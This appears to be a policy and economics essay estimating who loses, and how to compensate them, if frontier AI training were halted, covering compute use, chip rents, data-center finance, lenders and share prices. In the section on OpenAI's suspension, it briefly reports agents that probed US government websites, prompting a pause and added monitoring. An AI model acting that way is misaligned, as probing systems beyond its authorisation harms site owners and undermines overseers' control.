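# Who bears the costs of halting frontier AI development and how to compensate them

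## What a halt would stop and what it would leave running

A frontier training halt is a binding order to stop training AI models above some threshold of capability or computing power. Unless the order goes further, people can keep using existing models. No government has issued such an order. Calls to pause or slow AI development go back to at least 2023, mostly from people who fear that companies will build systems they cannot control.

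A halt would cost a great deal of money, and the losses would fall on shareholders and lenders, firms that make chips or own data centers, construction workers, towns that counted on the tax revenue, and countries that supply parts. A government that ordered a halt would have to decide which of them to compensate, how much, and with whose money, and it couldn't do that without knowing exactly what would stop.

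### Training, inference and the work in between

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights. During training, chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights little by little until the model's output improves. Inference comes afterwards, when chips run the finished model to answer users' questions. Developers pay for training long before customers buy anything, and their revenue comes from inference.

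Before a lab starts the final training run for a new product, it runs smaller experiments, generates artificial data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs for released models. By that estimate, a ban on final runs alone would directly stop about a tenth of the research computing. The rest could legally continue, although a lab has much less reason to test ideas for a model that it isn't allowed to train.

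A second complication is that an unqualified exemption for "inference" would also cover some capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on how to track AI's part in AI research, distinguishes inference that serves customers from "internal inference", in which a lab runs its own finished models as coding and research agents. The chips do the same thing in both cases, but a lab is doing capability research when its finished model writes the code for the next one.

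### Who sells what to whom

Nvidia and a few others design the specialized chips. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud and data-center owners such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, buy chips by the hundred thousand, house them and in most cases rent out time on them. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are younger companies in the same rental business, usually deep in debt. Frontier labs, which train the most capable models, rent computing power ("compute") and sell subscriptions and access to their models.

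OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing capacity from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, reportedly on long contracts, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was about $16.3 billion, and Anthropic's was about $6.8 billion. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies own. Some firms both train models and rent out computing capacity. SpaceX, which trains its own models through xAI, agreed this year to rent Anthropic a whole data center and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

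These contracts determine who a halt would affect first. A lab barred from training would still owe rent, and its landlord would be safe as long as the lab could pay. The chip maker has already sold the chips, but its next orders would be in doubt. Nvidia's annual report gives some indication of how much the company depends on AI labs. It mentions one "AI research and deployment company" whose purchases of cloud services from Nvidia's customers account for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI takes the company to be OpenAI.

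Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put AI capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at the five hyperscalers named above would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. Past that point, a company has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings to keep building.

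The latest estimate of how much computing goes to training comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers 2025. The estimate is firmest for OpenAI, which split its computing about evenly between research and development (including training) and inference. In 2024, research and development had taken the larger share. Anthropic leaned further toward research and development in 2025. Epoch AI bases this on press reports of $4.1 billion for training and a profit margin that implies about $2.7 billion for inference.

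The five largest frontier developers used perhaps 35% to 45% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If all five divided their computing as OpenAI did, their research and training took about a fifth of the world total, and their final training runs took a tenth of that, or about 2% of the total. The assumption is crude, but the estimate shows that most AI chips were doing work a halt would permit.

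A halt could still be expensive, because the trillion dollars a year pays for growth. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, and its suppliers build for customers they expect to keep growing. A halt would remove a modest part of present use and possibly a much larger part of the use investors are counting on.

### Counting in FLOP

Proposals for a halt usually draw the line in FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform when they train a model. The total for a training run is

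training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

Nvidia's H100, the chip Epoch AI uses as its reference, is rated at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. At half that speed, sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s, would take about ten minutes if a single job could use all of it.

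### Three designs

The cost of a halt depends on its design. The mildest design considered here comes from Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, he asked the industry and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the building of AI far smarter than humans until someone can do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. A temporary ban on large training runs, with few other restrictions, falls between the two.

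| Design | What stops | For how long | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown (Amodei) | Using a new frontier model to improve the next one during a waiting period; training or release past a capability threshold without matching safety gains | 60 to 90 days per model; longer at a threshold | The lab that waits, through later sales and a smaller lead |
| Temporary ban | Training runs above a set FLOP threshold | A fixed term, perhaps five years | Labs that owe rent on chips they hired for training |
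| MIRI agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP; unapproved training above 10^22; research toward more capable general AI | Until the danger passes, potentially decades | Labs and their researchers; chip makers soon after, as orders stop |

Amodei proposed a slowdown rather than a strict halt, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his plan is useful as the low end of the cost range. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

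On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that includes a "speed limit", a period in which a lab may not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. This would close the gap left by an exemption for inference, because it restricts how a lab uses the finished model internally. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 for itself. The company also postponed its next big training run from November to January at the earliest.

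Hardly any chips go idle under such a rule. The lab loses time, and how much that sets it back depends on whether its competitors are waiting too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description for a lab that waits alone, but if every lab waits the same six weeks, no lab's lead shrinks and most of the disadvantage disappears.

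Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's proposal to block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." If those improvements took years, the planned slowdown would become an expensive halt with no end date.

Current policy is nowhere near a halt. In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of AI development.

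The cost of a temporary ban depends mostly on what happens to the chips that were used for training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing proposals, lists three uses for a lab's computing power: serving customers, advancing capabilities and doing safety research. If a ban stops the second, the chips can move to the other two. For most training chips, the best permitted use (the most valuable use a halt still allows) is probably serving customers.

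Some evidence suggests that customers would take the chips freed from research. In the registration statement it filed before its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that demand for computing has historically exceeded its capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers from this that Anthropic turns away business to keep chips on research, and so values an hour of research above the revenue the same hour would earn from customers. If that is right, a ban costs the lab the difference between the two values, which is much less than the chip's whole value. Market data also suggest strong demand. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for model output was growing much faster than supply.

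Still, those figures come from a market in which better models kept arriving. Moving all of OpenAI's research chips to serving customers would roughly double its inference capacity, and if every lab did the same in the same month, prices would fall, perhaps a long way. Demand might also stop growing once the product stopped improving. The shortage therefore suggests that a short ban would cost little, but it is much weaker evidence about a long one.

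The length of a halt also matters because chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, an owner who stored training chips during a three-year ban would then compete against hardware that does more than twice the work per dollar. Scher and colleagues give five years as an example of a shorter pause and doubt that it would be enough.

The MIRI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some models that anyone can already download took more compute to train than the upper limit allows. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both could keep running, but a company could not legally train a new model on that scale.

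A limit on computing alone would not stop models from improving. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year as researchers find better methods, so a training run at 10^24 FLOP would produce a stronger model every year. That is the argument for restricting research as well, which would also hurt the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do this work, whom a limit on computing alone would mostly spare. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

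Owners would keep their chips, but any cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check that it was running existing models or doing other permitted work. Data centers would therefore still have business. Chip makers would fare worse, because they would lose their fastest-growing customers and the agreement would also impose export controls.

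Scher and colleagues designed their 2025 draft agreement to take effect before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once such a system exists, they warn, controls must cover inference as well as training. Their assumption about timing now looks outdated. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors across the industry. If he is right, a government that followed MIRI's reasoning today might have to restrict some existing models too. The halt would then affect the part of the business that earns revenue, and cost estimates that assume otherwise would be far too low.

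### Which losses count as costs of the halt

A halt would reduce the value of many people's assets. Adding up those declines would badly overstate the cost of the halt, because some would be matched by gains to other people and some would have happened anyway.

Take a cluster of chips worth $100 million on the day of the order (the figures are invented). Without a halt it would have been worth $80 million a year later, simply because better chips came out. With the halt it is worth $50 million. The owner is down $50 million and will probably blame the government for all of it. But $20 million would have gone anyway. Suppose another $10 million reflects lower rents from tenants who do the same work as before on the same machines; those tenants are $10 million better off. That leaves $20 million that nobody receives, because chips stand idle or do less valuable work:

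$50 million decline = $20 million baseline loss + $10 million transfer + $20 million resource loss.

The baseline loss is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what an asset, share or job would have been worth without a halt, which no one can observe. Owners will argue for a high baseline and the treasury for a low one. Epoch AI's analysis supports a low estimate, since it sees no guarantee that rapid growth in AI capital spending will continue after 2026. It expects the largest labs to use up the spare share of the world's chips within a few years. After that, sustaining fourfold annual growth in computing would require more than doubling capital spending every year. If spending would have stalled in 2028 without a halt, a supplier could not fairly claim compensation for orders it would have lost in 2029 anyway.

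Some of the losses from a halt would be gains for someone else. Cheaper chip rental would help universities and small companies at the expense of cloud owners. The lab with the best model when the halt begins may gain, since its rivals could no longer train a better one. Labs also do some of their research to take customers from each other, and what a lab loses by stopping that research is offset by the gain to rivals who keep those customers.

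Resource losses are what society as a whole gives up, including half-finished data centers with no good second use, skills that lose their value, and the better models that users would have had. If companies cancel $1 trillion of construction and equipment, suppliers lose those sales, but the electricity, steel and labor remain available for other purposes, so most of that sum is not a resource loss. Society loses only the value the AI use would have had beyond the next best one. Compensation is itself a transfer, from taxpayers or other funders to recipients. It can change who bears the cost of a wasted building, but it cannot undo the loss.

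## Estimating losses on chips and data centers and tracing them to lenders

Chips would probably account for most of the loss on physical assets because they make up most of a data center's cost. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, about $35 billion of which goes to Nvidia. Chips also go out of date within years, while buildings last for decades, so even a fairly short halt could use up much of the time in which the chips can earn money.

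### A valuation rule for chips

Stranded value is the discounted difference between what an asset would have earned without a halt and what it earns in its best permitted use:

stranded value = sum over the remaining years t of (B_t − H_t) / (1 + r)^t.

B_t is what the owner would have earned in year t without a halt, after running costs, and H_t is what the owner earns in that year under the halt. In the last year, both include the asset's second-hand price. The discount rate r reflects investors' preference for money now over money later. At a rate of 10%, a payment of $100 due in a year is worth about $91 today.

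Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips with four years of life left, and customers rent them 70% of the time, or 613 million hours a year. If a halt shifts training chips to inference worldwide and the rent falls from $3 an hour to $2, the owner loses $613 million a year, or about $1.9 billion over four years, discounted at 10%. If the chips sit idle instead, the owner loses the full $3 an hour but saves perhaps $0.50 in electricity and other running costs, so the loss over the same period is about $4.9 billion at the same discount rate. These inputs are illustrative, and the estimates are sensitive to them.

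| What happens to the 100,000 chips | Loss |
|---|---|
| Rent falls from $3 to $2 for one year, then recovers | $0.6 billion |
| Rent falls by $1 in the first year and by less later, because all rents decline 23% a year anyway | $1.4 billion |
| Rent falls from $3 to $2 for four years | $1.9 billion |
| Rent falls to $2 for four years and customers take only 50% of the hours | $2.8 billion |
| Chips sit idle for four years | $4.9 billion |

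The 23% decline is consistent with new chips becoming 30% more cost-effective every year. It lowers the loss because an aging chip would have earned less rent anyway.

An owner would leave chips idle only if the rent fell below the running cost of $0.50. The $4.9 billion figure therefore applies when the order forbids every use, or when no customer would pay enough to cover the running cost. If a government paid $4.9 billion to an owner who could still rent the chips out at $2, it would overpay by $2.9 billion.

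The $3 rent is realistic for one kind of chip, Nvidia's H100. An index of actual deals put its rent at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That gap could double a claim. If the rent under the halt is $2, the loss on 100,000 chips is $1.4 billion using the transaction price and $3.0 billion using the advertised one. Owners will naturally cite advertised prices, so a government should require signed contracts.

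Newer chips rent for far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave implied prices of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300 in late November. Implied prices are less reliable than recorded deals. If the B200's rent fell by a third, as in the example, the loss on 100,000 of them would be about $6.2 billion.

It is very uncertain whether rents would fall by a third. If the five largest developers moved all their research and training chips, perhaps a fifth of the world total, to other work, the supply for that work would grow by a quarter. Rents would fall by 20% if customers kept spending the same total amount, and by about a third if a 10% price cut brought in only about 6% more rented hours. During a shortage, customers may well respond more strongly than that, in which case rents would fall by less.

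A strict halt could eventually raise rents on existing chips. If chip makers sold fewer new chips, the old ones would face less competition and keep their value longer. Owners are unlikely to mention those better years, but the formula should include them to offset the bad ones.

### How fast chips lose value

The example assumes four more years of life, which is disputed. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half years. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the chips last only two to three years. He calculated that the big cloud companies would understate their depreciation (the yearly write-off for aging equipment) by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

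The neocloud CoreWeave depreciates its chips over six years. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in the same month that the company had rented a batch of H100s from an expired contract to a new customer at 95% of the original price.

Rents in 2026 support the longer estimates of useful life, at least for the H100. Nvidia began selling the chip in late 2022, and customers were still paying $2.74 an hour to rent it four years later. A chip with a useful life of two or three years would not rent for that much. But a shortage of computing power is holding rents up, and a surplus could quickly make old chips unprofitable to run, since they use more electricity than newer ones for the same work.

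The dispute matters a great deal if a government pays book value, the asset's value in its owner's accounts, and less if it pays for lost earnings. Suppose two companies each bought 100,000 identical chips two years ago for $4 billion. One writes them off evenly over six years and still has $2.7 billion on its books. The other uses three years and has $1.3 billion left. Under book value, the first company would collect twice as much because it assumed a longer life for the same chips.

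### Buildings, power connections, half-built sites and orders

The rent on a chip normally also covers the building and the electricity supply. Adding four years of lost building income to four years of lost chip rent therefore counts some of the same money twice. If someone else owns the building and the chip owner keeps paying for the space, the building's owner hasn't lost anything yet. The separate loss on a building is mostly the income it would have earned after the present chips wear out.

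How much value a data center loses depends on who uses it next. If only training is banned, it can house inference chips instead, and its value may hardly change. If AI work shrinks, the owner has to look for ordinary cloud customers, who need much less power and cooling per square foot and won't pay extra for equipment they don't use.

A power connection can outlast several generations of chips. Where getting a new connection takes years, a site that already has one is attractive to factories and other large electricity users. Some of that value comes from the long wait, which a halt would shorten as other data-center developers dropped out of the queue. An appraiser who used a connected site's price from before the halt would therefore overestimate its permitted-use value and underestimate the loss.

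The money already spent on a half-built site is a poor measure of the owner's loss. Suppose an owner has spent $1 billion on a site that needs another $1 billion and would have been worth $2.4 billion when complete. Just before the halt, the site was worth $1.4 billion. If the finished site would be worth $1.5 billion under the halt, the owner should still complete it. The unfinished site is then worth $0.5 billion, so the loss is $0.9 billion. If the finished site would be worth only $0.8 billion, the owner should stop and sell the land and equipment. If those sell for $0.2 billion, the loss is $1.2 billion. A program that reimbursed construction spending would give owners a reason to keep building in the second case.

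If a chip order is cancelled, the buyer may forfeit a deposit, and the maker may be left with stock it can't sell and commitments to its own suppliers. Nvidia had a loss of this kind in 2025. In April, the US government told the company that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion. In late May it reported a charge of about $4.5 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations, which was lower because it had reused some of the materials.

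Nvidia, the firm with the best information, overestimated its own loss by more than a fifth over about six weeks. In the following quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the remaining charge. A government that had paid the first estimate in full would have had to ask for some of the money back.

In another respect the charge was too small, because it left out lost sales. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter of the order, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The lost profit would be smaller than those revenues, but compensating for it could still cost far more than compensating for unsold stock. Nvidia could also reuse materials because demand for its other chips was booming. An international halt might reduce that demand too, and a chip maker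 would then recover less.

### Losses that would happen anyway

All these calculations depend on B_t, the earnings without a halt, and there are serious reasons to think owners overestimate it. In October, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) estimated that over $3.5 trillion spent on AI infrastructure would be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030 if investment continued at its present pace. Impairment is an accounting write-down an owner makes when an asset will no longer earn back its recorded value.

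*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast of $7.5 trillion in AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030. To cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030. Gartner expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, because most of what customers spend on AI goes to the companies that sell models and applications. It doesn't expect owners to reach the 12% return before the end of 2032.

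This is a weaker claim than a forecast that $3.5 trillion will be lost. A data center that earns 6% disappoints its investors but still has value, and one that opens in 2029 will have most of its earning life left when Gartner's count ends. About $6 trillion of the spending would come between 2027 and 2030, so most of the assets don't exist yet. A halt now might prevent some of the write-downs, since companies would cancel projects that were going to lose money.

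Overbuilding matters for compensation because it lowers the baseline against which the loss is measured. If it would have pushed the rent on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example down to $2 after two years even without a halt, then the halt costs the owner only two years of lower rent, and the loss drops from $1.9 billion to $1.1 billion.

Market prices already reflect expectations about policy, so they aren't a neutral alternative to forecasts as a baseline for estimating losses. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, just after midterm elections in which voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Some commentators blamed the prospect of regulation. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) puts more of the blame on overinvestment and points out that AI stocks had been falling for weeks before the vote.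 The earlier decline supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because investors may have sold in anticipation of the election. The paper also mentions an estimate that 41% of planned data-center capacity is in states that back a pause in building. An owner whose site would never have received a permit can't reasonably blame its loss on a training halt.

### What OpenAI's suspension of training cost

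The one real test of stopping frontier training was voluntary and short. On 25 September 2026, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes it as the second pause in three months. The company expected to "hit pause" again as other problems came up. By 23 October it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access for the models in training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

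The reports give no cost, so this estimate is rough. Research and development accounted for about half of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025, or some $600 million every four weeks. The 2026 bill is probably higher, but some of the research chips were probably still in use. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company shifted resources toward safety work during the summer pause. If it did the same in the autumn, the wasted computing was worth much less than $600 million, and the main loss was the delay to its next models.

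Restarting also cost money. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* on monitoring that OpenAI had introduced around its first pause. With a 20% overhead, a training run that used to need $100 million of computing needs $120 million. A government that lifted a halt on condition of better monitoring would impose a similar cost for as long as training continued.

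A four-week pause is poor evidence about a halt of several years. OpenAI could end the pause whenever it chose, and there is no sign that it stopped paying its landlords. The pause may even have saved OpenAI some money. *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that a coordinated slowdown could ease labs' finances, because they pay for one research cycle after another while also building capacity for customers. Hsiao finds no public evidence that this motivated the recent appeals to slow down. A lab's claim for compensation should be reduced by the training bills it no longer has to pay.

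### Following an unpaid dollar

The company that uses a chip, the company that owns it and the people who paid for it are often different. In June 2026 a group that included the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip maker Broadcom announced a platform to finance computing for Anthropic, seeking about $35 billion of debt for more than one gigawatt of capacity. According to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026), a special-purpose company buys the chips and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and the lenders rely on Anthropic's long-term commitments. The special-purpose company exists only to hold these assets and the debt on them. Broadcom is paid when it sells the chips, so afterwards the risk lies mainly with Anthropic, the special-purpose company and the lenders.

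Suppose a lab in a deal of this kind owes one dollar of rent, and a halt has left it with no use for the chips. (The terms that follow are invented, since the real ones are mostly private.) The contract is take-or-pay, meaning the lab pays for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it. As long as the lab has money, it pays the dollar, so its shareholders bear the loss and the lenders lose nothing.

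If the lab can't pay and the special-purpose company finds another tenant at a rent one-third lower, it collects 67 cents instead of a dollar. Out of the original dollar, 80 cents was owed to its lenders and 20 cents went to the investors who own it. The investors now get nothing, and the lenders are 13 cents short. Because the lenders are paid first, the investors absorb the first part of any fall in rent, but the more the company borrowed, the less this protects the lenders.

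Some lenders are also protected by a residual-value guarantee, a promise to pay if the asset is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. Meta gave one for its data center in Louisiana, for which a separate company raised $27 billion of debt. According to Meta's October 2025 announcement, the leases have a first term of only four years, Meta can extend them, and the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, Meta may owe the owner a capped cash payment. If a halt made Meta give up the site, the loss could therefore fall first on Meta's shareholders, and on the bondholders only if the drop in value exceeded the cap.

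*Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026) notes that the Louisiana deal keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet and cites a Wall Street Journal count of about $3 trillion in such off-balance-sheet commitments by nine technology companies. A government that looked only at reported debt would miss most of this exposure. If it added every commitment to every loan, it would count some of the same money twice, because the special-purpose company will repay its lenders with the rent its tenant has promised.

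Someone has to bear the 13 cents that the lenders lost. If the lender is a bondholder, the bond falls in price or the borrower misses a payment. If it is a private-credit fund, which makes loans outside the banking system and the public bond market, the fund marks down the loan and its investors have less. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, points out that much of this supposedly private money belongs to the general public, through pensions, life insurance and 401(k)s (US personal retirement accounts).

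Who bears the loss at that point depends on the kind of saving. A life insurer owes its policyholders fixed sums, so its shareholders lose first, and policyholders are at risk only if the insurer fails. An employer with a traditional pension plan has to make up any shortfall. A saver with a 401(k) has no such backing and ends up with a smaller account. Most savers would lose very little from one failed data center, because their funds hold thousands of other investments. If many data centers failed in the same year, diversification would help much less.

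Tracing losses through to the lenders shows where compensation claims overlap. The lab could claim for rent on chips it can't use, the special-purpose company for rent it didn't receive, and the lender for a loan that went bad. If the government paid all three claims in full, it would pay for part of the same loss three times. Paying the lab so it can keep up its rent would protect everyone further along the chain from loss, including lenders who had charged high interest to take this kind of risk.

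### When a contract lets someone out

Contracts often contain clauses about government action that could change who bears the losses. A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event beyond its control, and many such clauses list government orders among those events. The clause mostly helps the party that has to deliver something, such as the data-center owner. It usually doesn't excuse a tenant from paying, and it doesn't apply just because a contract has become unprofitable.

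A change-in-law clause determines who bears the cost when new rules make a contract more expensive to perform or limit what the parties can do. Landlords use these clauses to pass on the cost of newly required equipment or inspections. A tenant with enough bargaining power may get the right to renegotiate or leave if a new law forbids its intended use of the property. In loan agreements, the clause generally protects the lender, who can charge the borrower for new regulatory costs or ask for early repayment if the loan itself becomes unlawful.

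If a halt stops training but permits inference, the owner can still deliver working chips and the tenant can still use them for customers. Under ordinary contract wording, force majeure wouldn't apply and the tenant would keep paying. A tenant that had negotiated a right to exit if it lost its intended use might be able to leave, depending on whether the contract describes that use as "training" or simply as "computing". That wording could shift billions of dollars from one company to the other.

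If the government orders the facility to close, the owner can't deliver. Force majeure then protects the owner from a claim for breach of contract, but in many agreements the tenant can stop paying for the service it isn't getting. The loss then moves from the tenant to the special-purpose company and its lenders. Some financing leases instead require rent in all circumstances, so the tenant keeps paying for chips that no one is allowed to use. A stricter halt therefore increases the total loss and may also shift it from technology companies to pension savers. Because the split depends on the contracts, a government should read the main ones before it chooses a design for the halt.

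### A lender's loss without a halt

In October 2026, CoreWeave's lenders took a large paper loss even though AI development had not been halted and the company had not missed a payment. Bonds it had sold in June, which pay 9.625% a year and mature in 2032, fell below 80 cents on the dollar on 14 October. Their yield, the return a new buyer would earn if CoreWeave paid in full, rose above 15%.

Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, could not identify one clear cause but thought rising interest rates might have contributed. OpenAI, a major CoreWeave customer, was then in the third week of its pause, but they don't mention this as a factor. By 6 November, CoreWeave's bond yield was above 16%. Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, relays a CNBC report that linked the rise to new political obstacles to data centers.

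CoreWeave's lenders face different risks. 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, breaks down the roughly $35.6 billion the company owed at the end of June. About $13.6 billion was term loans that the company draws on as it builds, $5.1 billion was equipment finance, and $16.6 billion was senior notes and convertible bonds. The bonds that fell are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on particular chips. Lenders with chips as collateral can seize and sell them, but after a halt they might all be selling at once.

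Financial trouble at a data-center tenant also hurts its landlords' lenders. 龙 reports in *CoreWeave暴跌15%，AI算力生意遭遇融资考验* that bonds of Galaxy Digital and Core Scientific, which lease data-center space to CoreWeave, weakened too. The price of insuring CoreWeave's own debt implied a more than 50% chance of default within five years. Intrator answered that the company had $104.2 billion of orders, enough to cover everything it owed. Those orders are worth that much only if CoreWeave can afford to build what it has promised and its customers can pay for it.

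The fall in price makes it harder for a government with a compensation fund to decide how much to pay for such bonds. If it paid face value, someone who had bought at 80 cents on the dollar would make a 25% profit from the halt. If it paid the market price on the day before the order, it would avoid that windfall, but rumors of the order might already have lowered the price.

It's also unclear whether a halt would hurt CoreWeave's lenders at first. Brannin McBee, a co-founder, said the company would immediately have strongly positive cash flow if it stopped building, according to 鲍 in *CoreWeave股价暴跌15%债券入困境*. That is plausible as long as existing customers keep paying, because the company planned $35 billion to $39 billion of capital spending this year, nearly three times its expected revenue. The danger comes later, because CoreWeave's data center leases are longer than its customer contracts.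 This mismatch worries the credit analyst Jordan Chalfin, who asked why customers would renew if there were a surplus of computing power. A long halt could produce such a surplus, and lenders might then lose money years after the order, when the contracts came up for renewal.

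## Estimating losses to shareholders

Shareholders would lose sooner than lenders. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so its price drops as soon as investors expect less growth, even if the company pays every bill on time. In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, tried to estimate how far prices would fall. He wanted to know how much of his own money was at risk and how strongly people would oppose a pause.

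His median estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, would immediately lose 27.8% of its value, or $20 trillion. After a year it would still be down 17.6%.

### What produces the 27.8%

In McCluskey's scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Progress in capabilities slows to a fifth of its normal speed and spending on training falls by 90%, though cheaper computing leads to some extra inference. After the pause, regulation continues and progress rises to half the unrestricted rate.

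In McCluskey's scenario without a pause, economic growth rises gradually to 30% a year by 2040. He presents this growth mainly as what investors would be predicting in 2028. Annual AI revenue grows from $930 billion in 2027 to $200 trillion in 2040, nearly twice what the whole world economy produces today. With the pause, it reaches only $26 trillion.

Very little of that gap arises during the two-year pause, which accounts for $1.8 trillion of lost revenue. Before discounting, 88% of the total falls between 2036 and 2040. Revenue drops 2% in 2028, then grows 33% in 2029 with the pause still in force and 38% in 2030 after it ends. Without a pause, it would have grown about 60% a year. In this model, lifting the pause therefore raises growth only slightly. Most of the loss comes from slower growth in the decade afterwards, which is why a four-year pause costs shareholders hardly more than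 a one-year pause.

| Assumption | Range tried | Immediate fall in S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | 0.4 to 0.95 | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| Dependence of near-term AI value on new training | 0.25 to 0.8 | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Growth in available computing | 40% to 80% a year | 24.1% to 30.8% |
| Speed of progress after the pause, against no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% |
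| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% |
| Easy uses for AI still to come | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% |

Changing the first two assumptions together widens the range to 18.9–35.9%. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because all of these tables assume a 30% growth rate and no bubble in share prices before the pause. McCluskey calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary". If investors had overpaid, as Gartner's forecast of poor returns suggests, some of the $20 trillion would have disappeared even without a halt.

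A halt can only erase expected growth that is already included in share prices. McCluskey expects AI's power to surprise investors, mostly in 2027, so his estimate starts from share prices that reflect that surprise. Shareholders would lose less if the halt were ordered earlier, because prices would include less expected growth.

The losses vary a great deal by sector.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after a year |
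|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | 12% | 0.6% |

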